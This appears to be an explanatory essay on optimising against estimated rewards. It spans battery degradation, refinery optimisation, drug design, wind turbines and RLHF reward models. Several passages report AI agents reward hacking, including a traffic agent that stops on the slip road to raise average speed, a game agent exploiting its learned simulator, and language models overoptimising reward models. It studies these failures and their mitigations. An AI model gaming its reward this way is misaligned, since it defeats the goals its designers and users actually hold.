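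Fast-charging agents are easier to test because fast charging wears cells out quickly. Researchers could use Attia and colleagues' equipment to compare several trained agents with a conventional charger and a fixed sequence of currents, scoring each by real capacity loss. Tests at gentler charging rates would take longer, but probably months rather than years.

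## Other plants and products optimised on an estimated quantity

Oil refineries and chemical plants have a problem much like the battery operator's. Software picks the temperatures and flows that earn the most in a model of the plant, but the real plant responds differently. Engineers call this plant-model mismatch and have worked on it for more than forty years. They can usually measure the effect of a new setting within minutes or hours and correct it, whereas a battery operator has to wait months.

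### When refitting a model is not enough

Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016), in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, list three sources of mismatch between a model and its plant. The model's parameters may be wrong, its equations may be wrong, or conditions may change in ways that nobody measures. The most intuitive remedy is for the software to adjust the parameters until the model's predictions match the latest measurements, move the plant to the settings that look best in the adjusted model, and repeat.

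This works well when only the model's parameters are wrong. Suppose the operator in the depth-of-cycle example could measure each day's wear. If the estimated wear is 16d², one measurement corrects the 16 to 8, and the agent moves to the best depth, 0.625.

Refitting can fail when the model's equation is wrong. Suppose the model assumes that wear rises with the cube of depth, as cd³, and the software refits c every day. The depth settles at about 0.417, where the model predicts the day's wear exactly, at €1.39, so further refitting changes nothing. But profit is 11% below the best possible, because the model puts the slope, the cost of extra depth, at €10 per unit when the true figure is €6.7.

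Forbes and Marlin proposed a test for such cases, restated by Marchetti and colleagues. A model is adequate if the optimisation procedure, applied at the plant's true optimum, would stay there, even if the model is quite wrong elsewhere. For the two-step method, *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) describes the condition as requiring the model's optimum to match the plant's for at least one set of parameter values.

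The cubic model has such a value, since its optimum is at a depth of 0.625 when c is about 8.5. But fitting it to the wear measured at that depth gives a c of 12.8, which moves the optimum to 0.51. The fitting step therefore also has to select the right value. A straight line does even worse, because its only candidate is 10d, which makes every depth look equally good.

Applying the test in advance requires knowing the true optimum. Marchetti and colleagues therefore call the conditions for the two-step method difficult to achieve and to verify.

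### What refinery software promised

*Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (2016) examines two commercial optimisers that choose settings for crude oil distillation units at Brazilian refineries. Both use the two-step method. The detailed results come from one optimiser, which ran 1,000 times in three months with a model of about 100,000 equations. Its refitting step reached a solution in only 59.7% of the runs.

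Eleven of the fitted parameters described the oil's composition. For many of them, successive estimates often differed by as much as 20%, although the runs were about an hour and a half apart and the oil changed only about once a week. The software was probably adjusting its description of the oil to compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. The same could happen to a degradation model that an operator refits after every check-up. Its predictions of state of health might improve while its parameters described the battery less and less accurately.

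In every completed run, the optimiser predicted a higher profit than the current settings would give, because it proposes only changes that look like improvements. The median predicted gain was 0.01%. The study then compared each prediction with the profit calculated at the start of the next run. The median difference was negative, meaning that profit fell short of the prediction more often than not. Attia and colleagues' optimiser similarly overestimated the charging protocols it ranked highest.

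Both profit figures come from the optimiser's model, so they don't measure what the refinery earned. Comparing them shows that the predicted gains were too small to distinguish from the model's fluctuations. According to the study, acting on them could even have lowered profit.

### Correcting the model with measured slopes

Modifier adaptation leaves the model's parameters alone and corrects its slope. The engineer measures how fast the plant's cost changes as a setting changes, compares this with the slope in the model, and adds the difference to the model as a straight-line term. The software optimises the corrected model, moves the plant, and repeats the procedure at the new setting. For the battery,

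corrected wear = estimated wear + (true slope − estimated slope) × d

where both slopes are the ones at the current depth.

If the estimated wear is 16d², the agent starts at a depth of 0.3125. At that depth, wear actually increases with depth at a rate of 5, but the model's estimate is 10. The corrected wear is 16d² − 5d, which makes the best depth 0.469. The next table shows this model and two others over three corrections. In a half step, the battery moves only halfway to the best depth under the corrected model.

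| Estimated wear | Starting depth | After one correction | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16d², full steps | 0.3125 | 0.469 | 0.547 | 0.586 |
| 4d², full steps | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4d², half steps | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 6d, full steps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With 16d², each correction halves the distance to the best depth and cuts the lost profit by three quarters, from 25% to 6.3%, then 1.6%, then 0.4%. Apart from the added line, the model still overstates wear by a factor of two throughout.

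With 4d², full steps overshoot. The battery alternates between depths of 1 and 0.25, which both earn €2 a day, so the operator gains nothing from the corrections. In general, each full step multiplies the distance to the best depth by

1 − (true curvature ÷ model curvature)

The true curvature is 16. The model 16d² has a curvature of 32, giving a factor of ½, and 4d² has a curvature of 8, giving −1. A model that exaggerates the curvature is therefore safe but slow, while one with half the true curvature or less needs damping. With the 4d² model, half steps land exactly on the best depth. In practice, engineers also damp the steps because full steps make the procedure sensitive to measurement noise.

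The straight line 6d has no curvature, so the corrected model's optimum is either full cycles or none. The battery earns €2 one time and nothing the next, which is half of what it would have earned without any correction. If the depth could change by only 0.05 at a time, the battery would settle into moving between 0.60 and 0.65 and lose less than 0.2% of the best profit. But the measured slope would then determine the direction of each move and the limit would determine its size, so the wear model would contribute nothing.

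A theorem in the review by Marchetti and colleagues explains why the method can tolerate such poor models. If the procedure converges, it converges to a point that meets the plant's own first-order conditions for an optimum. In the example, this is a depth at which the true cost of extra wear equals the extra earnings. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, which requires a model with suitable curvature. A strictly convex model, in which each extra unit of depth costs more than the last, always passes the adequacy test, but a model in which wear levels off with depth could fail it.

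### A fuel cell and a kite

Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues (2020) go further in *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme*, arguing that "model accuracy is not an important issue" for this method. They support this with two tests on real equipment.

In one test, the software steered a small power kite in figures of eight to maximise the pull on its line. The researchers used a simple model to find which features of the path mattered most, and chose its height and curvature. Gusts made single readings too noisy, so the researchers averaged the pull over seven loops, which took about half a minute. With slope corrections, the average pull rose from about 80 kg to about 135 kg. When the kite flew its starting path again at the end, the pull returned to about 80 kg, so a change in the wind is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

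The other test used a commercial fuel-cell system that makes electricity from methane. The system had four adjustable inputs, and its best settings lay where four operating limits met, so the limits alone determined those settings. The software only had to measure the model's error in each limit, without estimating any slopes. At an output of 1 kilowatt, electrical efficiency rose from about 55% to 64% in two hours. The software did not wait for temperatures to settle between adjustments. Efficiency reached 64.5% in the first half hour and then fell slightly as the system warmed up, so the early readings were a little too favourable.

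Both gains are relative to the starting settings, which may have been worse than the best settings according to the uncorrected model, so the tests don't isolate the value of the corrections. They show that a crude model can guide real equipment well when good measurements arrive quickly. Neither objective included wear, which would have taken far longer to measure.

### Why batteries resist this remedy

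*Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) calls estimating the plant's true slopes "the tricky part" of modifier adaptation. The simplest method compares the plant's cost at two nearby settings. If the settings are too far apart, the slope estimate is inaccurate because the cost curve bends between them, and if they are too close, measurement errors outweigh the difference in cost.

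In the example, comparing depths of 0.625 and 0.725 overestimates the slope by 0.8 and gives it a random error about 14 times that in each wear figure. To know the slope to within 10%, the operator has to measure the difference in wear to within 10 cents a day, or about 3% of the daily wear.

Suppose this wear amounts to 2.5 percentage points of capacity a year, similar to the wear of the home batteries measured in Aachen, and a full capacity test has a random error of half a percentage point. An operator who runs one battery at each depth and tests both batteries at the start and end would need more than twelve years to reach that precision. With a hundred batteries at each depth, it would take about fifteen months.

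Running many units side by side is an established method. Marchetti and colleagues mention fuel-cell stacks as a suitable case, and a large grid battery also contains many similar modules. The method needs one more group of units than there are settings to adjust, so adjusting discharge depth, charging rate, resting charge and temperature would take five groups. The modules would also have to age alike, and modules in warmer parts of a container may not.

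Fifteen months is long enough for only one correction. By the next one, the battery is older and its wear may depend differently on depth. The review warns against estimating slopes from past data gathered under different conditions, but a battery that ages slowly provides little other data. A measured slope is in percentage points of capacity, so the operator still has to put a price on each point.

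Even plants that respond within hours seldom use procedures that measure slopes. *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* reports that these were "virtually absent" from industry in 2016, because the experiments take time and interrupt production. For batteries, a faster measurement on real cells would help more than a better correction formula. Attia and colleagues' early-life predictor is progress towards one, although the cells it worked on were charged unusually harshly.

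### Molecules scored by learned predictors

Some drug-design programs generate molecules and search for those with the highest activity against a chosen protein, as predicted by a model trained on molecules with known activity. In 2019, Renz and colleagues tested whether such a search finds promising molecules or ones that merely score well on the model. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) repeated the experiment and disputed its interpretation.

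Renz and colleagues took three public datasets, each for a different protein, and split each in half. They trained one predictor on the first half and used its score, between 0 and 1, as the objective. As checks, they trained two more predictors, one on the same half with a different random seed and the other on the second half. All three were of the same type and had similar accuracy on test data, so chemists would normally treat them as interchangeable.

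Renz and colleagues then ran three different search methods. The objective score rose steadily, but the two check scores reached much lower values and sometimes fell during the search. They concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the one predictor used as its objective, and suggested stopping a search when the check scores stop rising.

Langevin and colleagues tested whether the predictors agreed before any search. They set aside a tenth of each dataset before training, added chemically similar molecules to get smoother statistics, and scored them all. The predictors already disagreed about the molecules with the highest objective scores. For these, the objective score differed from the score of the predictor trained on the other half by about 0.3 on average in all three datasets. For the protein EGFR, the top molecules had objective scores of 0.5 to 0.6 and check scores below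 0.2.

They then calculated the check scores to expect if the search exploited nothing. For each invented molecule, they drew check scores at random from set-aside molecules with a similar objective score. The actual check scores never fell below the 95% range of these draws. Ordinary disagreement between the predictors could therefore explain the whole gap.

The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove that no exploitation occurred. A wide range is easy to stay within, and few of the set-aside molecules had high scores. The datasets were also small, with 667 to 842 molecules each, of which only 40 to 140 were active.

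In a second experiment, Langevin and colleagues built two tasks in which the predictors agreed before the search began. For one, they chose a new dataset, paired similar molecules, and split the data in half so that each half had one molecule from every pair. For the other, they kept one of the original datasets but changed the predictor to make it less likely to learn chance patterns. The objective and check scores now stayed close throughout the search.

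They conclude that the original gap came largely from the data and predictors. They are probably right, but they also changed where the search began. Renz and colleagues started from a random sample of a large chemical database, while the new searches started from the set-aside molecules, which resemble the training data. A search that begins near the data may be less likely to reach molecules on which the predictors disagree. Running the predictors that agree from the old starting point would separate the two effects.

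The distinction matters less in practice than in theory. If equally accurate predictors give their highest scores to different molecules, optimising against one will produce molecules that score poorly on the others, whether or not the search widens the gap. Li and colleagues' three ageing models, which fitted the same cells about equally well, pose the same risk. A battery operator could adapt Langevin and colleagues' test by fitting two wear models to separate groups of cells and comparing their predictions on the schedules for which one model predicts the least wear. If the predictions already differ on those schedules, neither model is ready to be used to guide an agent.

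Agreement between predictors does not ensure that a molecule is plausible either. In the new tasks, some of the invented molecules were still chemically implausible, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. All three predictors gave them high scores because none had learned to detect these problems. Neither study synthesised its molecules and tested them in a laboratory, so the evidence concerns disagreement between estimates and shows little about the molecules' real activity.

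Later reviews still treat the problem as open. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* describes exploiting accidental patterns in a score as reward hacking, and *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* lists "surrogate misalignment" among the persistent failures of molecule design.

### Fatigue in wind turbines

Wind turbine wear resembles cycle ageing. Each swing in load adds a little fatigue to the blades, and no instrument measures the damage from a single manoeuvre. A turbine leaves slower, more turbulent air behind it. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind steers this wake aside, which can raise the farm's total output but changes the loads on the turbines downstream.

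Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents to balance power against blade fatigue for three simulated turbines. The reward was the gain in power over a conventional controller, minus a penalty when estimated blade fatigue rose by more than a set limit of 10%, 20% or 30%. A small neural network, trained on detailed simulations of a turbine, estimated fatigue from the turbine's angle and the wind in four parts of the rotor, averaged over ten minutes.

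The researchers tested one agent for each limit in a 50-minute simulation with turbulence the agents had not met in training. All of them produced more power than the conventional controller. The agents with limits of 20% and 30% kept fatigue below the level caused by an agent with no limit. The agent with the 10% limit exceeded it at times, and it also produced more power than the one with the 20% limit. Åstrand and colleagues suspect it had learned to operate so close to its limit that unfamiliar turbulence pushed it over. One test run per limit is too few to show how often this would happen.

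The same network calculated the penalty in training and the fatigue in the test, so the study can't reveal the network's errors. For example, an agent can adjust a turbine every ten seconds, but the network receives ten-minute averages, so it may miss the fatigue from turning back and forth. Åstrand and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rainflow counting for the evaluation. That would be a more independent check than most of the battery simulations had, because rainflow counting would use the detailed load history that the averages discard.

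The penalty would also have gaps even if the fatigue estimate were perfect. It compares the most heavily loaded turbine under the agent with the most heavily loaded one under the conventional controller, so a lightly loaded turbine can take on much more fatigue before any penalty applies. The penalty covers only bending at the blade roots in one direction and leaves out the tower and the other components.

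*WFCRL* (2025), a set of standard test problems for wind-farm agents, uses a cruder load estimate in one of its simulators, based on turbulence and differences in wind speed across the rotor. It scales the load penalty to about the size of the reward for power. This keeps either term from dominating training, but it also sets the weight on wear without regard to what a worn blade costs the owner.

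## What stronger optimisation does to a faulty reward, and what limits the harm

The harm from a faulty reward depends partly on how hard the agent searches. The more schedules it compares, the more likely it is to choose one whose wear the model underestimates. One reason is that picking the highest of many reward estimates tends to select estimates that are too high by chance. Another is that a strong search reaches schedules unlike any in the data used to build the model.

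### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a planner compares 100 schedules that would all earn the same, and its estimates of their earnings are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate will on average be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is €0.50 a day, the chosen schedule will on average earn about €1.25 a day less than estimated. This bias comes entirely from picking the highest estimate, and decision analysts call it the optimiser's curse.

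Real schedules differ in value. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, the winner's estimate is too high by about 1.8 standard deviations, because a high estimate now partly reflects a good schedule. The winner is also about 1.8 standard deviations better than the average schedule, while the best of the 100 is about 2.5 better. The chosen schedule will fall short of its estimate but still be much better than a random choice. A larger search improves the choice further, since with 10,000 schedules the overestimate and the true advantage both rise to about 2.7 standard deviations.

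*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general limit on this bias. The paper studies language models that score other models' answers, but the mathematics applies to any score. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of K options is overestimated on average by at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the error, which is 3.0 for 100 options and 4.3 for 10,000.

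The limit depends on large errors being very rare. Suppose instead that every estimate is exact, except that one schedule in 1,000 is scored 10 standard deviations too high. The best-scoring of 10 schedules is then on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best-scoring of 100 is 2.3 better. A set of 1,000 usually includes at least one schedule with an inflated score, which ranks first, so the average advantage drops to 1.4.

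If the reliability of each estimate is known, a planner can correct for the curse by shrinking each one towards the average. This improves the forecast, but it changes which schedule is chosen only if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 2 above average with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.6, while a score of 2.5 with an error of 1 shrinks to 1.25, so the planner should prefer the first schedule. A battery planner should therefore discount the schedules whose wear is least well known.

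### Leaving the region where the model was fitted

The wear estimate 3d in the depth-of-cycle example came from tests at half depth or less. As an agent deepens its cycles step by step from half depth to full depth, its proxy reward doubles from €3.50 to €7. The true reward rises from €3 to about €3.13 at a depth of 0.625, then falls to €2. A weak optimiser that stopped after a few steps would have done well with this model.

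Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019) gives these effects separate names. In regressional Goodhart, or the optimiser's curse, selecting for a high score also selects for error. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship fails outside its observed range, as with the estimate 3d. The other two varieties have different causes. In causal Goodhart, someone changes a quantity that correlates with the goal but does not cause it, as when an agent raises a battery's measured capacity by resting it before a check-up. In adversarial Goodhart, another party exploits the measure for its own aims, as a manufacturer would if it adjusted the reported state of health to avoid warranty claims.

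Collecting more data from ordinary use reduces the regressional error but does little about the extremal error, because ordinary use rarely covers the extreme conditions where that error arises.

### More capable agents with the same proxy

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. With five of the nine faulty rewards, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, true reward fell suddenly at some network size.

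One of the sudden changes happened where cars join a motorway. The true reward depended on commuting time, but the proxy used average speed. Small networks learned to merge their car smoothly, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their car on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the stopped car never reached its destination.

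Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. Letting a battery controller adjust the current more finely increases its capability in the same way, so a wear model that was adequate before the change may not be adequate after it.

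The kind of error seemed to matter. Declines occurred with one of the four proxies that had wrong weights, three of the four that replaced one quantity with another, and the only one that covered too small an area. If the same holds for batteries, putting the wrong price on wear would be less dangerous than measuring wear wrongly. But Pan and colleagues designed the proxies themselves, and nine are too few to settle the question.

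In most of the tasks, proxy and true reward were still positively correlated after training, even where the true reward had fallen, so a good correlation did not prevent the problem. The researchers also tested three simple detectors, which compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### An agent that trained in its own simulator

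Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a simulation of a video game, which a neural network had learned from 10,000 rounds of random play. In the game, monsters throw fireballs and the player scores by surviving for up to 2,100 time steps. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these did not work in the real game.

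Raising a setting called temperature made the simulation more random. The researchers trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each agent in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The result at that temperature was therefore due more to the missing monster fire than to any skill at exploiting the simulator.

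Randomness helped because a trick that depends on one precise error in the simulator fails when the simulator behaves slightly differently each time. Too much randomness made the game too hard to learn. To find the best temperature, Ha and Schmidhuber tested each agent over 100 rounds of the real game, which takes minutes. An engineer could similarly vary the wear model at random during training, but finding the right amount of variation would take months of ageing tests.

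### Why true reward can rise first and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically. As in the proof about hackable rewards, each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward is a slope across that space. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. An agent inside the solid moves straight up the proxy's slope, and the true reward rises too if this direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's slope. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

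Suppose a battery agent controls two quantities, the amount of trading and the time spent fully charged, each between 0 and 1. Trading adds €2 per unit to both the proxy and the true reward. Time at full charge adds €1 per unit to the proxy, because the battery is ready for price peaks, but subtracts €1 per unit from the true reward once calendar ageing is counted. The agent starts with both quantities at zero and follows the steepest increase in the proxy, so trading rises twice as fast as time at full charge. When trading reaches its limit, time at full charge is 0.5 and the true reward is €1.50. After that, only time at full charge can increase, and as it rises to 1, the proxy rises from €2.50 to €3 while the true reward falls to €1.

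This suggests a rule for stopping training early. The designer sets an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two slopes, and stops training when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepness of the proxy. In the example, the angle is 53 degrees, which gives a threshold of about 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit on the first stretch and only 1 on the second, so the agent stops at the turn, with the full €1.50.

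The rule prevented a decline in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the environment. Reward is lost because the rule stops early enough to prevent a decline for every possible true reward within the angle θ, including many that would have kept rising. If the proxy in the example had been correct, stopping at the turn would have lost €0.50 of a possible €3.

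The protection also disappears if the real angle is larger than θ. To estimate the angle, a designer needs some access to the true reward, which a battery engineer's judge model can only approximate.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models also train on an estimate, because human approval is too expensive to collect for every answer during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to score well with the reward model.

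A reward model reduces many qualities to one number. According to Wang and colleagues, that number tends to reflect easy features, such as length, neat formatting and an authoritative tone. These features correlate with good answers in the training data and are easier to produce than better reasoning.

In 2023, Gao and colleagues trained reward models to imitate a reference reward model that stood in for human judgement. As optimisation against the trained models continued, the reference score rose and then fell, though it fell less with larger reward models and more training data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the growing gap between the trained models' scores and the reference score as the measure of overoptimisation.

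Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a similar design. They optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored it with a larger, more robust one. The average score from the larger model fell steeply, from 16.37 before this training to 9.16 after it. As in the battery simulations, the larger model's score was only a better estimate of the true reward. They did not train on it for comparison, because they found that a language model could hack it too.

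Afrin and Shihab tested five learned judges on school mathematics problems, which have definite answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems, and the judges scored them. About 3% of the answers were correct. On the 120 problems in the final test, picking the answer with the highest average score gave a correct one 10% of the time. A perfect judge would have managed about 37%, because the other problems had no correct answer among their 32. The judges therefore helped, but missed most of the available gain. Choosing among 32 answers is a mild form of optimisation, so the experiment is weak evidence of what months of training against the same judges would do.

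The comparison with battery wear is limited because wear leaves a physical trace that a capacity test eventually measures, while human approval has no such test. A second opinion is only another judgement that may share the same bias towards long, confident answers. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges, from different model families, that they had kept out of the panel. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where there was no answer key and so no good way to tell which judge was right.

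A battery planner is also easier to correct than a model trained with RLHF. If the price of wear is wrong, an engineer can change one number and the next day's schedule will reflect it, whereas RLHF builds the preference into the model itself. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues on economic grounds that building preferences in works well when the objective is stable and correct, but reduces flexibility when objectives change and can amplify an error in the learned reward. A battery agent trained on a fixed price of wear is similarly inflexible, because it has to be retrained when the price changes.

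### Staying near known behaviour

RLHF developers usually limit the damage by penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Laidlaw and colleagues give this practice a theoretical basis. They call a proxy correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under an existing policy. They also define reward hacking relative to that policy.

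They prove that the gain in true reward from a new policy is at least

(1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the existing policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits to situations and actions differ from the old one's. If the bracket is positive, the true reward must have improved.

Suppose r is 0.9 and a battery's existing policy runs a full cycle on 10% of days. If a new policy does so on 20% of days and is otherwise the same, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the new policy raises the proxy by more than 0.15 standard deviations. The required increase is 0.58 standard deviations if the new policy runs a full cycle on 50% of days, and 1.31 if it does so every day. If the existing policy never runs a full cycle and the new one does, χ² is infinite and the theorem guarantees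 nothing.

Most RLHF systems instead use KL divergence to limit how much the probability of each action changes. This may not be enough when small changes add up. In the insulin task, slightly lower doses at each step eventually took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a battery agent that charges only a little more each hour than the old controller can end up leaving the battery fully charged every night. KL divergence also grows only with the logarithm of the change, so it penalises very unusual behaviour less than χ² does.

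The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. In the tomato task, a robot has to water plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a spot from which all the plants look watered.

| Task | Existing policy | Proxy, no limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
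| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a limit, every agent did much worse than the existing policy. The χ² limit on visits prevented this in all four tasks. In the language-model experiment, where limits on actions and on visits are equivalent, the score rose to 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs.

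In the traffic and insulin tasks, the agents with the χ² limit still achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward brought. In the epidemic task they achieved only 11%, presumably because the best policy was very different from the existing one. The results also slightly overstate how well the methods would work in practice, since the table uses the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it required the true reward.

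A battery operator would have trouble applying the theorem directly because the correlation r refers to individual decisions, and nobody can measure the true wear from one decision. Staying close to an existing policy also preserves its mistakes. If an operator already leaves batteries full overnight and the wear model omits calendar ageing, stopping earns the agent no extra reward. In the year-long trading test on real cells, a strong penalty for leaving the revenue-only schedule could have ruled out the much gentler schedule that did best.

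### Penalising uncertain predictions

Another approach is to train several models on the same data, or on different samples of it, and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever their predictions differ. The agent can go anywhere the predictions agree without being penalised. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes this kind of pessimism as the usual response to model exploitation when an agent must learn from a fixed set of data.

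In the depth-of-cycle example, suppose an engineer fits two wear models to tests at half depth or less, the line 3d and the correct curve 8d². An agent that uses their average runs full cycles and nets €2 a day. If the engineer adds half the difference between the models to the average as a penalty, the agent in effect uses whichever estimate is higher. It then stops at a depth of 0.625 and nets the full €3.125.

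Now suppose both models are straight lines, 3d and 3.2d. At full depth they differ by only 20 cents, so the penalty is almost zero and the agent runs full cycles, although the true wear is about €5 higher than either model predicts.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind in a planner for simulated robots and other control tasks. Several networks estimate the long-term value of a situation, and the planner subtracts a small multiple of the product of their estimates' mean and standard deviation. Over 24 tasks, the planner improved on the policies it started from and could outperform leading alternatives. The main comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the new planner also searches differently and reuses earlier plans. The formula would also need to change for batteries, because the mean can be negative when a battery is losing money, and the penalty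 then becomes a bonus for uncertainty.

Pessimism about unfamiliar options reduces reward whenever one of them is good. Like the wear estimate 12d, pessimism also tends to preserve uncertainty about untested patterns of use, because an agent that avoids them produces no data about them.

### Shortening the model's predictions

An agent that trains in a simulator can also limit how far ahead it simulates, so that small errors have less time to accumulate, in line with the result on the safe horizon. But Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, point out that short simulations lead to short-sighted decisions. They instead continue each simulated run until the models' predictions of the next step differ too much or the uncertainty accumulated over the run passes a limit, so runs through familiar states can be long.

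In a test on a small one-wheeled robot that falls over easily, the agent raced substantially better than a conventional planner after 11 minutes of data from the real robot. In a related method, a second agent learned to block actions that would lead to failures or uncertain situations. This reduced failures about a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the average failure rate.

These results are impressive, but the robot corrected its model with fresh data after each round, and a battery would take months to produce equivalent data. A short horizon is also a particular problem for wear, since most of the cost comes years later. An engineer can compensate by penalising the agent for lost capacity at each step, but that brings back the problem of how large to make the penalty.

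The method of Frauenknecht and colleagues also assumes that the models are unbiased wherever they agree. If all the models leave out plating, the simulation does not stop during the charges that cause it.

### Repairing the model with comparisons

Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to correct the simulator itself. A person picks the more physically realistic of two simulated sequences of events, and training then raises the probability that the simulator gives to the chosen sequence. The question has to be about realism, because someone asked which sequence is better at the task might choose one in which a robot reaches its goal by passing through a wall. To save effort, the researchers ask mostly about situations in which several versions of the simulator disagree.

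In a simulated 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 targeted comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of comparisons about randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, 100,000 random comparisons made the simulator worse, while targeted ones improved it.

Each comparison carries little information, however. A simulator trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to roughly match the error of one trained on 1,000 ordinary observations. The labels came from a program that knew the right answer, so they contained none of the mistakes people would make. The study also measured the simulators' accuracy, and a more accurate simulator doesn't always produce a better policy.

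The method suits errors that anyone can see, such as an object passing through a wall. Bhamidipaty and colleagues do not claim that it can teach subtle physics. A battery engineer might reject a simulation in which a cell cools during fast charging, but no one can look at two simulated days and tell which has the more realistic capacity loss. Asking mainly about cases where versions of the simulator disagree also misses any error they all share.

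### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge has overrated it by 3 points. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation based only on them can distinguish the two cases. Likewise, if five wear models all predict low wear from a hard charge, their predictions alone cannot show whether the wear is low or all five models underestimate it.

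Averaging several models helps only with the errors they do not share. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. Four independent judges would halve the excess of 2.5 standard deviations in the winner's score among 100 equally good options. With an effective number of 1.5, the excess is still about 2.0.

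In the mathematics experiment, averaging the scores from panels of five judges still helped. The panels picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and they overestimated the quality of the chosen answer less. More complex ways of combining the scores, including taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement, did no better than a plain average.

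A battery engineer can make degradation models' errors less similar by building in different ageing mechanisms and fitting each model to different cells. Retraining the same kind of model on the same tests mostly reproduces the same errors. Even varied models can leave out the same thing, so finding a shared error takes outside evidence, such as a capacity test under the schedule the agent chooses.

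Testing each battery only once can mislead, because the test's measurement error enters the comparison with every model and looks like an error the models share. Afrin and Shihab show that a second measurement with independent errors solves this. For each battery, the engineer calculates a model's error once from each test and multiplies the two results. Averaging these products over many batteries cancels the tests' errors and leaves the model's. Errors that affect both tests, such as the temporary gain in capacity after a long rest, do not cancel.

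The method needs a lot of data to give a firm guarantee. In the mathematics experiment, 80 pairs of answers were far too few to put a useful limit on the judges' errors, and the researchers estimate they would have needed about 100,000.
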